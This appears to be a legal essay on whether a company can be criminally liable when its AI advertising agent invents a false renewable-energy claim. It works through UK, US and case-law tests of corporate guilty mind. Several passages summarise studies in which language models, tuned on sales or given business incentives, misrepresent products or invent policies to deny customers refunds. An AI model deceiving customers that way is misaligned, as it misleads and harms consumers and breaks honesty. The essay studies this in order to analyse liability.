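# Corporate criminal intent and AI-generated green claims: can a company be guilty when no person in it is?

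## What happens when a company's AI makes a false green claim that nobody intended?

Corporate criminal liability allows a state to prosecute and punish a company itself, in addition to the people who work for it. A green claim is a statement about the environmental effect of a product or company, and a misleading one counts as greenwashing. Companies have begun to let AI systems write and publish their green claims, some of which are false although no employee meant to deceive anybody. Many serious offences require a guilty mind, and courts have usually looked for a company's guilty mind in a person who runs it or works for it. If everyone involved was innocent, it is hard to see whose mind a prosecutor could rely on.

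In a hypothetical case, a large laundry detergent company hands its advertising to an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks with little human input. The agent writes and publishes adverts and answers customers' questions. The marketing department tunes it on sales, so wording that sells more detergent becomes the pattern for later wording. After a few weeks, the agent begins to write that the detergent is "made with 100% renewable energy", although company records show 40%. Nobody asked for the claim, and nobody reviews the text before it goes out.

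The detergent example comes in three versions, which differ only in what people at the company knew:

- In the no-warning version, nobody saw the risk. The company tested the system before launch, the tests turned up no invented claims, and it occurred to no one that any would follow.
- In the known-risk version, a manager knew that the system sometimes invents claims. She had seen it credit another product with an award that did not exist, say, and she let it go on publishing without review. She did not know about the renewable-energy claim.
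- In the split-knowledge version, two employees each held half of the truth. An engineer at the plant knew the 40% figure but never read the adverts. A colleague in marketing had read the adverts but had no idea what the true figure was.

Customers read the same false sentence in all three cases. The example excludes a manager who orders the false claim, or who leaves it up knowing it is false, because that would be ordinary deception with a new tool and would raise no special puzzle.

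### How the claim can arise without a deceiver

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes two relevant behaviours of current AI systems in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The first is hallucination, where a system gives a false answer, sometimes about things that do not exist. These answers often look highly credible, and lawyers who relied on them have cited non-existent cases in court. The second is reward hacking, where a system optimises an outcome in a way that its developers did not intend and may not have expected.

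Either could produce the detergent claim. "Made with 100% renewable energy" is a stock phrase in green advertising, and a language model trained on a lot of advertising may use it to fill a gap in the product description. If adverts with the phrase sell better, tuning the model on sales then makes the phrase more common, whether or not the factory runs on renewable energy.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated a very similar arrangement. They gave two small, freely downloadable language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, product descriptions from Amazon's electronics listings and asked them to write a one-paragraph sales pitch "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty simulated customers, each with a short biography and all played by another language model, compared two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one. The researchers then trained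 the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments, and neither method took the pitch's accuracy into account.

To measure the effect, they had a further model, GPT-4o, check pitches for 1,024 products outside the training set. It looked for anything that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, a test they took from American consumer protection law. Their headline result is a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% gain in sales. The 14% is relative. Misrepresentation by the Llama model went from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to about 27. (The two headline numbers also come from different training methods, though the sales gain under the method that produced the 14% was nearly the same, at 5.9 points.)

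Even that small rise is uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the passes gave 2.54% both before and after training, so nearly the whole increase comes from one low reading of the untrained model. For Qwen, the share rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the simpler method, but the trained model hardly sold any better than the untrained one, which doesn't fit well with the idea that higher sales came with more falsehood. The clearest result came when El and Zou repeated the exercise with customers described by age, sex, education, place and income. Llama's misrepresentation then rose from 2.44% to 3.58% under the comment-prediction method, and every pass after training was higher than every pass before it.

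For the detergent company, the starting rate may matter more than the rise. At 2.28%, a firm that published 10,000 adverts would put out more than two hundred misleading ones before any tuning. One of the study's examples is a pitch for a Garmin watch case whose product description did not mention silicone. The pitch written before training mentioned no material. After the simpler training method, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the second it described a "soft and flexible silicone material". Human readers preferred the tuned Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so a marketing department that watched only its sales would have had no reason to complain.

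Both of those models are small, and weak by the standards of 2026. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests eighteen models, including several leading commercial ones, as customer-service staff. The falsehoods concern customers' rights. In a typical case, the rules entitle a customer to a refund on the original card, but the company would rather keep the money in-house. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about the customer's entitlement, with no customer present and no business incentive, and scored only the cases where it answered correctly. They then gave the model a private business objective that favoured refusing the customer, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a simulated customer for up to ten turns.

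On average, the models made false claims in about 24–25% of the scored cases, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.5 made none and Claude Opus 4.8 almost none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in about 53% of cases. In a larger pool of false claims, which included runs where the researchers had told the models to deceive, 82–96% of the claims outside debt collection involved an invented company policy.

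In the detergent example, giving the AI agent access to the 40% figure would not guarantee a truthful advert, since models that had just given the right answer went on to give customers the wrong one. The company's choice of model could also matter a great deal. The study casts some doubt on El and Zou's finding about the effect of training, however, because false claims did not rise significantly when its researchers trained models with rewards that favoured the company. It seems that some systems will state falsehoods under a commercial incentive alone, but it is less certain whether tuning them on sales makes them noticeably worse. Both studies relied on simulated customers.

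An AI may also repeat a false number from a document. In one exchange from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played the seller of a used car, under permissive instructions and with a strong incentive to sell. It told the buyer that the car had "just 90,000 km on it", which was the figure in the listing. The true figure was 150,000. A single transcript can't show how often this happens, but an AI agent could plausibly pick up "100%" from an old draft or a supplier's brochure in much the same way.

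### An act, a guilty mind and a defendant

A company is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued and, in many countries, stand trial for a crime. A court cannot imprison it, so the usual punishment is a fine. A company cannot act or think by itself. A person, or now a machine, performs the act, and a legal rule treats it as the company's own. Lawyers call this attribution, and they use the same word when the law treats a person's state of mind as the company's.

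For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt both that the defendant committed the act the offence forbids, such as making a false statement, and that they had a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The Law Commission gives the example of perjury, where the prosecution must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true. A witness who swears to something untrue by honest mistake is not guilty of perjury, even though the mistake may do just as much damage.

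A guilty mind can take several forms. The most familiar are intent, knowledge and dishonesty. Recklessness is less demanding, and means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Strict liability offences require no guilty mind, though the defendant can often escape liability by showing that it took proper care. In all three versions of the detergent example, nobody knew that the advert was false. But in the known-risk version one person was aware of a risk, and in the split-knowledge version the company had all the facts, though no single employee had put them together.

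The AI agent that wrote the sentence cannot be a defendant. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, as the Law Commission points out. Giving them some form of personality is only a proposal, which the Commission itself describes as potentially radical. Some rules make a company answer for a crime that somebody else has committed, but software cannot commit a crime, so the agent's conduct alone cannot trigger those rules. In the customer-service experiment, a model "knew" the truth if it answered a neutral question correctly. That definition is useful for sorting lies from ignorance in a laboratory, but such knowledge does not amount to the knowledge of a legal person.

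That leaves the company and the people in it as possible defendants. The Law Commission warns of "liability gaps", cases in which no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system did. Whether the detergent example falls into one depends on both the act and the mental element of the offence. This section considers the act first.

### Whose statement is it?

A company's state of mind hardly matters unless the company made the statement. In an example about false communications to investors, the Law Commission assumes that the company "made" what its AI system wrote. Civil courts have had to decide whether a company makes the statements its AI produces, and so far they have mostly ruled against the companies.

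The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund in time, but Air Canada refused.

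Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. ("Agent" here means a person who legally acts for another.) The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

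The decision is modest authority. It comes from a tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal's reasons do not depend on generative AI. The Munich Regional Court had to address generative AI directly in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 against Google. Two publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes in response to a search. In January 2026, searches that combined a company name with the German word for "scam" had produced a summary linking the publishers to fraud and subscription traps, because the system had mixed them up with other firms.

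Google argued that it ran a search engine, which displayed third parties' information automatically. Under German law, the operator of an ordinary search engine becomes liable only after somebody has drawn its attention to an obvious infringement. The court refused to apply that rule to the summaries. It held that they were Google's own content and that Google was therefore directly liable. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court reasoned that an AI Overview restructures its sources into a new narrative and produces assertions that appear in none of them, and that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the linked sources. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling was not final in June 2026,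 when Google said that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

A detergent maker is in a weaker position than Google was. Google could argue that it was passing on what others had written about another business, whereas the detergent maker is advertising its own product under its own name. A much closer case came before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, also in May 2026. Aesthetify, a German company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports that the chatbot described the two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title that neither held. A consumer association sued. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, and therefore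 as its own breach of competition law. The court also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). This judgment was not final either, and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

These are all civil cases, which a criminal court would not have to follow, and some of their reasoning suits criminal law better than the rest. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* identifies three grounds in the Munich judgment: the summaries use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave the victims without a remedy. The first two concern authorship and would apply equally to the detergent advert. The third concerns compensation and protection for the person harmed, which supports civil liability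 but is a poor reason for a conviction. A defendant could also argue that an offence of "making" a false statement needs a human maker. Still, the detergent company chose the AI agent, gave it the job of advertising and published the result as its own, so a criminal court would be unlikely to accept that the statement was someone else's or no one's.

The same cases do not help with the question of a guilty mind, because the claimants did not have to prove one. Moffatt had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of its chatbot, which a company can do without knowing of any error. Air Canada did know of the error by February 2023, when a representative admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. That date would matter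 a great deal to a prosecutor, but the tribunal did not need it to decide the claim.

In the two German cases the claimants wanted an order to stop, which German law grants without proof of fault. The Hamm case shows how different this is from a criminal trial. The two doctors presumably knew which titles they held, but the consumer association could win without proving that they also knew what the chatbot was telling patients.

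## Which green-claim offences require proof of a guilty mind?

Some criminal offences resemble these civil claims because the prosecutor does not have to prove that anybody knew the statement was false. A company can commit one of these offences even if everyone who works there is innocent. Other offences require knowledge or dishonesty, and a prosecution for one of them may fail unless the law can treat somebody's state of mind as the company's. The no-warning version of the detergent example shows the difference, since nobody in it has guilty knowledge to attribute to the company.

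### Misleading consumers

The main UK consumer offences are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its rules on unfair trading came into force on 6 April 2025 and replaced regulations from 2008. Under section 237, a trader commits an offence by engaging in an unfair commercial practice that involves a misleading action. For the detergent advert, a prosecutor would have to prove:

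- that the advert was something a trader did, or failed to do, in promoting or supplying a product to consumers
- that it gave false or misleading information about the product
- that it was likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken.

Nothing on this list concerns what the trader knew. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) classes the offence as strict liability in its guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), and confirms that a prosecutor need not prove intent.

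The effect on consumers is not hard to show either. A transactional decision can be as small as visiting a shop or clicking through on a website. The average consumer is hypothetical, so the prosecutor needs no evidence that the advert misled a real customer. If the company aims its adverts at a particular group, the court considers an average member of that group. The CMA suggests that people who are especially concerned about the environment may be more susceptible to misleading environmental claims. The difference between 40% and 100% renewable energy could easily change which detergent such a person buys.

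The company might still argue that the advert was the software's act, not its own. The CMA rejects this argument in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. That guidance is not law, and it mentions only civil sanctions. But the statutory definition also covers omissions, and failing to check or withdraw the advert would be the company's own omission, whoever wrote the text. The no-warning version therefore seems to satisfy every element of the offence.

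A false eco-label might be easier still to prosecute. The 2024 Act lists 32 practices that are always unfair, including the misuse of trust marks, and most of them are offences whatever their effect on consumers. If an AI agent gave the detergent an eco-label it had not earned, the company could be in breach of one of these. But a trader that claims to follow an environmental code of conduct and then breaks it does not commit an offence, although the practice may be unfair and open to civil action.

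A convicted company faces a fine, and an individual can go to prison for up to two years. The prosecutor must bring the case within three years of the offence or one year of discovering it, whichever is earlier.

### Due diligence when software made the claim

Section 238 gives the company a due diligence defence. It must prove that the offence had one of several listed causes, such as an accident or another person's act, and that it was properly careful and took every reasonable step to prevent the offence.

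The courts have set a demanding standard of care, which Business Companion, a trading standards advice website for businesses, summarises in its guidance on product safety. A business that does nothing is unlikely to have a defence. It needs a system of control that takes account of the risks, and it must make sure that the system works and keep it under review. The defence fails if the business could have taken another reasonable precaution and did not. What is reasonable depends partly on the size of the business, so a large detergent company would be expected to do more than a small one.

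The CMA's guidance on AI agents gives some idea of what a court might expect. The CMA wants businesses to test an agent before deploying it, monitor it afterwards and have a person actively check its results. Somebody with appropriate experience should regularly review any AI-generated marketing campaign, especially its public statements. In the no-warning version, the defence would probably fail, because the company tested its system but then let it publish for weeks without review, although the true figure was in the company's own records. The company would also struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because the CMA has warned businesses since March 2026 that AI models can hallucinate.

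The clean test result is also weaker evidence of care than it may appear. In El and Zou's experiment, the Llama model misrepresented the product in 2.28% of its pitches before any training on sales. At that rate, a company that tested 30 adverts would find nothing wrong about half the time, and one that tested 200 would find nothing wrong about 1% of the time. The detergent company also kept tuning its system after launch, so even a large test would have covered an earlier version. A court would need to ask how many adverts the company tested and whether it ever repeated the test.

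A company that sampled its adverts every week, compared the energy claims with the plant's figures and still missed this one for a few days would have a much better case. The CMA asks for regular review but does not insist that a person approve every sentence in advance. There is also precedent for excusing a computer error. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary of *Berkshire County Council v Olympic Holidays* (1994), the Divisional Court upheld a travel agent's defence that a computer fault was to blame when it invoiced a customer for a different price from the one quoted.

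That case arose under an earlier statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and I would be cautious about applying it to a language model.

 

Language models are known to invent claims, so a careful business would plan for it. This differs from a booking system producing a wrong price, which is a malfunction.

### Is the software "another person"?

The company must also prove what caused the offence. Two of the causes in section 238 are the act or omission of "another person" and reliance on information from "another person". Software is almost certainly not a person in this sense, so the company is unlikely to be able to blame its AI agent on either ground. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in a UK statute normally covers human beings, companies and other bodies, and a computer program is none of these.

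Two other rules in the 2024 Act support that reading, because neither makes sense if the "person" blamed is a program. A defendant who blames another person must normally give the prosecutor written notice at least seven clear days before the hearing, with any information it has to help identify them. Section 239 then allows the prosecutor to charge that person with the offence.

The company may be able to blame somebody else, but it would still have to prove its own diligence. If the agent copied "100%" from a supplier's brochure, the company could argue that it relied on the supplier's information. If the firm that sold the agent had concealed bad test results, the company could blame that firm. Even an employee can count as "another person": in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket's shop manager was one.

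If there is nobody to blame, the company can plead "a mistake or accident". Parliament gave little guidance on what this means. In the committee debate on the bill, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 229* (2023), the opposition MP Seema Malhotra asked where the threshold lay, and the minister, Kevin Hollinrake, replied only that the defendant would have to prove the mistake or accident. A single invented sentence could plausibly count as an accident, but the argument is weaker if the sentence spread because the company had tuned the agent to repeat whatever sold best. The last listed cause, one beyond the defendant's control, looks even harder to argue, because the company could have added a review step or switched the agent off.

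The company can therefore use the defence without a human culprit, but the absence of one affects who else a court can convict. If a freelance copywriter invented the claim and the company had taken every reasonable precaution, the company would avoid conviction and the copywriter would be guilty of the offence instead under section 239. If software invented the claim, a successful defence could leave nobody to convict, unless the prosecutor could trace the offence to something a person did or failed to do, such as setting up the agent badly.

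### Recklessness without awareness of a risk

One offence in the 2024 Act does depend on the trader's state of mind. A trader commits it by knowingly or recklessly falling short of "professional diligence" in a practice that is likely to change consumers' decisions. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, measured against honest market practice or good faith in the trader's field. Publishing green claims that no person has reviewed might well fall below that standard, though market practice for AI advertising is still developing.

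Recklessness normally requires awareness of a risk, but section 237(5) removes that requirement for this offence. A trader who fails to consider whether a practice falls short of the required standard counts as reckless, even with no reason to suspect that it might. In the no-warning version, if nobody at the company ever considered whether publishing without review met that standard, the prosecution could use that failure as evidence of recklessness.

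The prosecutor would then not need to find an employee with a guilty mind. The company would want to identify someone who had considered the question, and the court might have to decide whether that person's thinking counted as the company's. The tests before launch would help the company, because they suggest that someone had thought about accuracy. But if the company lost on this point, it could not rely on due diligence, since the section 238 defence does not apply to this offence.

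### Fraud by false representation

Fraud is a far more serious charge, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for an individual and a fine for a company. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the defendant must dishonestly make a false representation and intend by it to make a gain or cause a loss.

The advert is a representation. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act (2006) confirm that a representation can be written, spoken or posted on a website. Under section 2(5), a court may also treat a representation as made when somebody submits it to a system that receives, conveys or responds to communications. The Home Office gives the example of a person entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. This rule covers people who lie to machines. It does not supply the state of mind that a human author would have had when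 a machine produces the falsehood, as in the detergent example.

Under section 2(2), an inaccurate representation counts as false only if its maker knows "that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading". Because of the words "might be", a director who approved the 100% figure while suspecting that it was out of date would have enough knowledge. In the no-warning version, the advert was inaccurate because the true figure was 40%, but nobody suspected this, so it was not a false representation within the meaning of the Act.

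The Home Office's notes describe the test for dishonesty from *R v Ghosh* (1982), which has changed since they were written. *Ghosh* required that the conduct was dishonest by ordinary standards and that the defendant realised it was. The Supreme Court rejected the second requirement in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), and the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Barton* (2020) that criminal courts should follow *Ivey*. A jury now decides what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, then judges the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Defendants can no longer rely on their own unusual moral standards, but the jury must still start from a person's actual knowledge or belief. Carelessly letting software advertise unchecked is not dishonest, even if ordinary people might disapprove of it.

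Intent to gain may be harder to prove when no person chose the claim. The gain must be in money or other property, but it need not materialise, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the claim deceived anyone. The law firm RPC, in *Green claims and corporate criminal liability* (2026), argues that a company clearly shows an intention to benefit when it puts a claim such as "carbon neutral" in an advert to attract buyers. That argument holds when a person has chosen the claim. In the no-warning version, everyone in marketing wanted to sell detergent, but nobody intended to do it by telling customers about 100% renewable energy. The agent's tuning favoured that sentence because it sold well, which does not show that any person intended to profit from it.

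A fraud prosecution would therefore fail on falsity, dishonesty and intent. Some UK offences require less. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, for instance, covers certain reckless statements to investors. But even recklessness, in its usual sense, requires awareness of a risk, and nobody in the no-warning version was aware of it.

### American fraud offences and the Green Guides

Most federal crimes in the United States also require a guilty mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to generative AI and criminal liability, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, that is, aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some require wilfulness, which means the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness instead, if the defendant deliberately avoided learning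 the facts.

Wire fraud is the most obvious federal charge for a false online advert. The prosecutor must prove a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences, and the use of interstate or foreign electronic communications to carry it out. An internet advert would usually satisfy the communications requirement. The scheme requirement involves an intent to defraud, and a defendant who honestly believed the statement lacks that intent. Some federal courts accept reckless indifference to the truth instead, which could matter in the known-risk version. In the no-warning version there was no scheme, and nobody disregarded a risk they had noticed.

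Criminal securities fraud could apply only if the claim reached investors, for example if somebody copied "100% renewable energy" from the adverts into an annual report. A criminal conviction under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a wilful violation, so an employee who copied the figure in good faith would not have the necessary state of mind.

Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers from offences of this kind. It compares them with the maker of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, whose attention had been on a streaming device. In the no-warning version, nobody obviously corresponds to that driver.

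The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Green Guides, last revised in 2012, advise against an unqualified claim that a product is made with renewable energy unless virtually all of the significant manufacturing processes are powered by renewable energy or by conventional energy matched with renewable energy certificates. With 40% renewable energy and no certificates, the detergent falls well short of that threshold.

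But the Guides are administrative guidance on how the FTC interprets the general ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act, so a company does not commit a federal crime merely by departing from them. The FTC would have to bring a civil case and show that the advert was deceptive, but it would not need to prove intent. Several states, including California, refer to the Guides in their own advertising laws. At federal level, though, the no-warning advert would probably be unlawful but not criminal, while in the UK the same advert could lead to a conviction.

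| Offence or rule | Mental state required | Must a court attribute a state of mind to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading action, 2024 Act (UK) | None, subject to a due diligence defence | No |
| Breach of professional diligence, 2024 Act (UK) | Knowledge or recklessness, including failure to consider the question | Not always, since a failure to consider is enough |
| Fraud by false representation, Fraud Act 2006 (England, Wales and Northern Ireland) | Knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, dishonesty, and intent to gain or cause loss | Yes |
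| Wire fraud (US) | Intent to defraud | Yes |
| Criminal securities fraud, 1934 Act (US) | Wilfulness | Yes |
| Green Guides (US) | None, because they create no offence | No |

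## How does the identification doctrine find a company's guilty mind?

To convict a company of fraud, a court has to treat somebody's dishonesty as the company's own. English judges developed the identification doctrine for this purpose. Under it, a company has the guilty mind of the few people, normally directors, who make up its directing mind and will. Parliament has since added a wider test that covers senior managers, but that test also requires a human being to have committed an offence.

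### A ship with bad boilers

The phrase "directing mind and will" comes from a civil case about a burnt cargo. In 1911 the tank steamer *Edward Dawson* left Novorossiysk for Rotterdam with leaking boilers and 2,011 tons of benzine. The ship met a gale in the North Sea, could not raise enough steam to make headway, ran aground off the Dutch coast and caught fire. The company that had bought the cargo sued the ship's owner, Lennard's Carrying Co.

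In civil law, an employer normally has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work. The Merchant Shipping Act 1894 made an exception for shipowners, who did not have to pay for cargo lost in a fire that happened without their "actual fault or privity" (privity means, roughly, knowing about the problem). An owner could therefore escape liability for its crew's carelessness but not for its own. When the owner was a company, the court had to decide what counted as the company's own carelessness.

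Viscount Haldane gave the main speech when the House of Lords (1915), then Britain's highest court, decided the case. He reasoned that a company is an abstraction, so a court must look for its will in a person who is "really the directing mind and will of the corporation". The obvious candidate was John Lennard, a director who managed the ship for the company. He knew about the boilers, or could have found out, and did nothing to keep the ship in port.

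The company had to prove that Lennard's fault was not its own. It lost because Lennard did not give evidence and nobody produced the company's articles of association, the document that sets out who may exercise its powers. A prosecutor could not win a criminal case this way, because the prosecutor would have to prove that Lennard was the directing mind.

Criminal courts took longer to settle on a rule. Lawyers once doubted that a company could commit a crime that needs a guilty mind, such as conspiracy. The courts had dropped that idea by 1944, when *Moore v I. Bresler Ltd* took company liability a long way further. The court held a company liable for false tax returns made by its secretary and a branch sales manager, even though the two had falsified them to hide their own thefts from the company. In 1956 Lord Justice Denning compared a company to a human body, in which the directors and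 managers who control it are the brain and other staff are merely the hands. His comparison left it unclear how to treat people in between, such as the manager of a shop.

### A misleading poster for washing powder

The leading case, the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), was about a misleading claim to consumers. In September 1969 a poster in the window of Tesco's shop in Northwich, Cheshire, offered giant packs of Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling below the normal price. One evening a shop assistant, Miss Rogers, found no reduced packs left on display, filled the space with full-price packs and did not tell the manager, Mr Clement. He should have checked the display the next morning, but he wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without looking at the washing powder. Thomas Coane, a pensioner, came in for a reduced pack, could not find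 one, paid 3s. 11d. and complained to an inspector.

Nobody meant to cheat him. The magistrates found that Clement would have removed the offer from the window or lowered the price if he had known. The case therefore resembles the no-warning version of the detergent example, except that two careless people, rather than software, caused the false claim.

Tesco faced a charge under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 of indicating a lower price than it was asking. This was a strict liability offence, with a due diligence defence much like the one in the 2024 Act. Tesco relied on the defence and named Clement as "another person" whose default had caused the offence.

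The magistrates accepted that Tesco had taken proper care but still convicted it and fined it £25. They thought Clement represented the company when he supervised his staff and so could not be "another person". The Divisional Court disagreed about Clement but upheld the conviction on a different ground: Tesco had delegated its duty of care to him, so his carelessness counted as Tesco's. Lord Reid noted that, by the time the appeal reached the Lords, the prosecution no longer disputed that Clement was another person, which left the Lords to decide whose diligence counted as Tesco's.

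All five judges found for Tesco. Lord Reid explained that while an employee acts on a company's behalf, a person who embodies the company acts *as* the company, so if his mind is guilty, the company's is too. Clement was not such a person. Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine". Tesco had several hundred shops, and a branch inspector who came every week, an area controller and a regional director stood between Clement and the board.

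The judges did not quite agree on who counts as the company. Lord Reid included the board, the managing director "and perhaps other superior officers", along with anyone to whom the board had delegated part of its management with full discretion. Viscount Dilhorne looked for a person in actual control of all or part of the company's operations who takes no orders from anyone else in the company about how to do the job. Lord Diplock looked only to the company's constitution, meaning the articles and any decisions the directors or shareholders had taken under them. A powerful employee with no formal grant of authority might therefore count as the company under Dilhorne's test but not under Diplock's.

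*Tesco* also affects the strict liability offences, because it limits whose carelessness can defeat a due diligence defence. If the detergent company had ordered a weekly check of its adverts and supervised it properly, one junior employee's failure to carry it out would not count as the company's own failure. But the company had ordered no check, and those at the top are responsible for setting up a system. Lord Reid warned magistrates not to accept "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". Lord Diplock added that if a company cannot identify the person whose default caused the offence, that shows a defect in how it has divided the duty of care among its staff, which is awkward for a business run by software.

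The decision soon drew complaints. In May 1971, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke told the Commons that nobody had envisaged a large concern escaping "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Nicholas Ridley, declined to change the law and suggested that prosecutors should aim at the guilty person, "not at anyone handy". Lord Reid had similarly pointed out that Clement himself could be prosecuted. That answer works when an employee is to blame, but there may be no such employee when software invents the claim.

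### The need for an identified person

Clement was too junior to count as the company, but *Tesco* did not settle whether prosecutors must always find someone senior enough. If an offence required bad conduct but no particular state of mind, a court might have looked at the company's conduct as a whole. The Southall rail crash, which killed seven people, raised this question. According to e-lawresources' *A-G ref no 2 of 1999*, both of the train's safety devices were turned off, and the driver missed two yellow signals and could not stop at the red. Prosecutors charged him and the train company with gross negligence manslaughter.

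The trial judge ruled that the company could be guilty only through the guilt of a human being. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association summarises the answers in *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000). A defendant could be guilty of this kind of manslaughter without evidence of their state of mind, but a "non-human defendant" could be guilty only if the evidence established that an identified person was guilty of the same crime. Lord Justice Rose wrote that it was "impossible to find a company guilty unless its alter ego is identified".

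This goes further than saying that a company's knowledge or intent must come from a person. Gross negligence depends on how far conduct fell below a proper standard, and a company's safety arrangements can fall below that standard even if no single manager's work does. The court still required a guilty individual. The train company did plead guilty to other offences arising from the crash and paid a £1.5 million fine, according to the same association's note on *R v Great Western Trains Co Ltd* (1999). Manslaughter by companies has had different rules since April 2008, but later courts have continued to rely on the *Reference* for the general principle.

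### A manager who lied about pollution

Identifying a plainly guilty person may not be enough to convict the company either. In the Court of Appeal case *St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011), an employee had deliberately lied about his employer's environmental record, which makes the case the closest precedent for a false green claim.

St Regis made paper and board at five mills. At the smallest, in Cullompton, the technical manager, Mr Steer, had to report each day on the solids in the water the mill discharged into a nearby river. He falsified the figures, and misleading reports went to the Environment Agency. A jury convicted both him and the company of intentionally making false entries in records that the mill's pollution permit required.

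The company's conviction depended on a judge's ruling before the trial. The judge reasoned that St Regis had entrusted Steer with managing its waste disposal, so his acts and state of mind in that work were the company's. The prosecution added that he reported to nobody at the mill on technical matters and represented the company in technical documents.

The Court of Appeal quashed the company's convictions. Lord Justice Moses applied Viscount Dilhorne's test and held that no jury could properly find that Steer met it. Steer reported to the mill's operations manager, who reported to the mill's managing director, who reported to managers and an environmental director at divisional level. The directors had also adopted an environmental policy that gave Steer no discretion to falsify records.

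The reporting line is the more convincing of these reasons. Hardly any company authorises its staff to lie, and if a written policy were enough to clear a company, even a dishonest managing director could not make it guilty. The courts have accepted that a company may be guilty of something it never authorised if the person who did it was its directing mind. Steer was not, because he had three or four layers of management above him. As in the Southall case, the company was still guilty of something, having pleaded guilty to fourteen breaches of its permit, none of which required a guilty mind.

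### How high is high enough?

The High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018) shows that even a chief executive may not be senior enough for their guilty mind to count as the company's. During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays raised billions of pounds from investors, including several from Qatar, to avoid a government bailout. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud, alleged that senior officers secretly agreed to pay the Qatari investors more than the commission stated in the published documents, and hid the extra money in two agreements for "advisory services", worth £42 million and £280 million. The SFO charged Barclays with conspiring to commit fraud by false representation, the offence discussed above for the detergent advert.

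The officers, including the chief executive and finance director, denied any dishonesty, and no court ever convicted them. The judges assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether they could make the company guilty.

A Crown Court judge dismissed the charges against Barclays, and Lord Justice Davis refused to let the SFO bring them again. The officers had been free to negotiate with the Qataris, but only the board and one of its committees could approve the final terms. The SFO itself alleged that the officers had deceived both. Davis held that the officers would have needed "entire autonomy to do the deal in question" to count as the bank's directing mind. Their seniority was relevant but could not make up for the missing authority.

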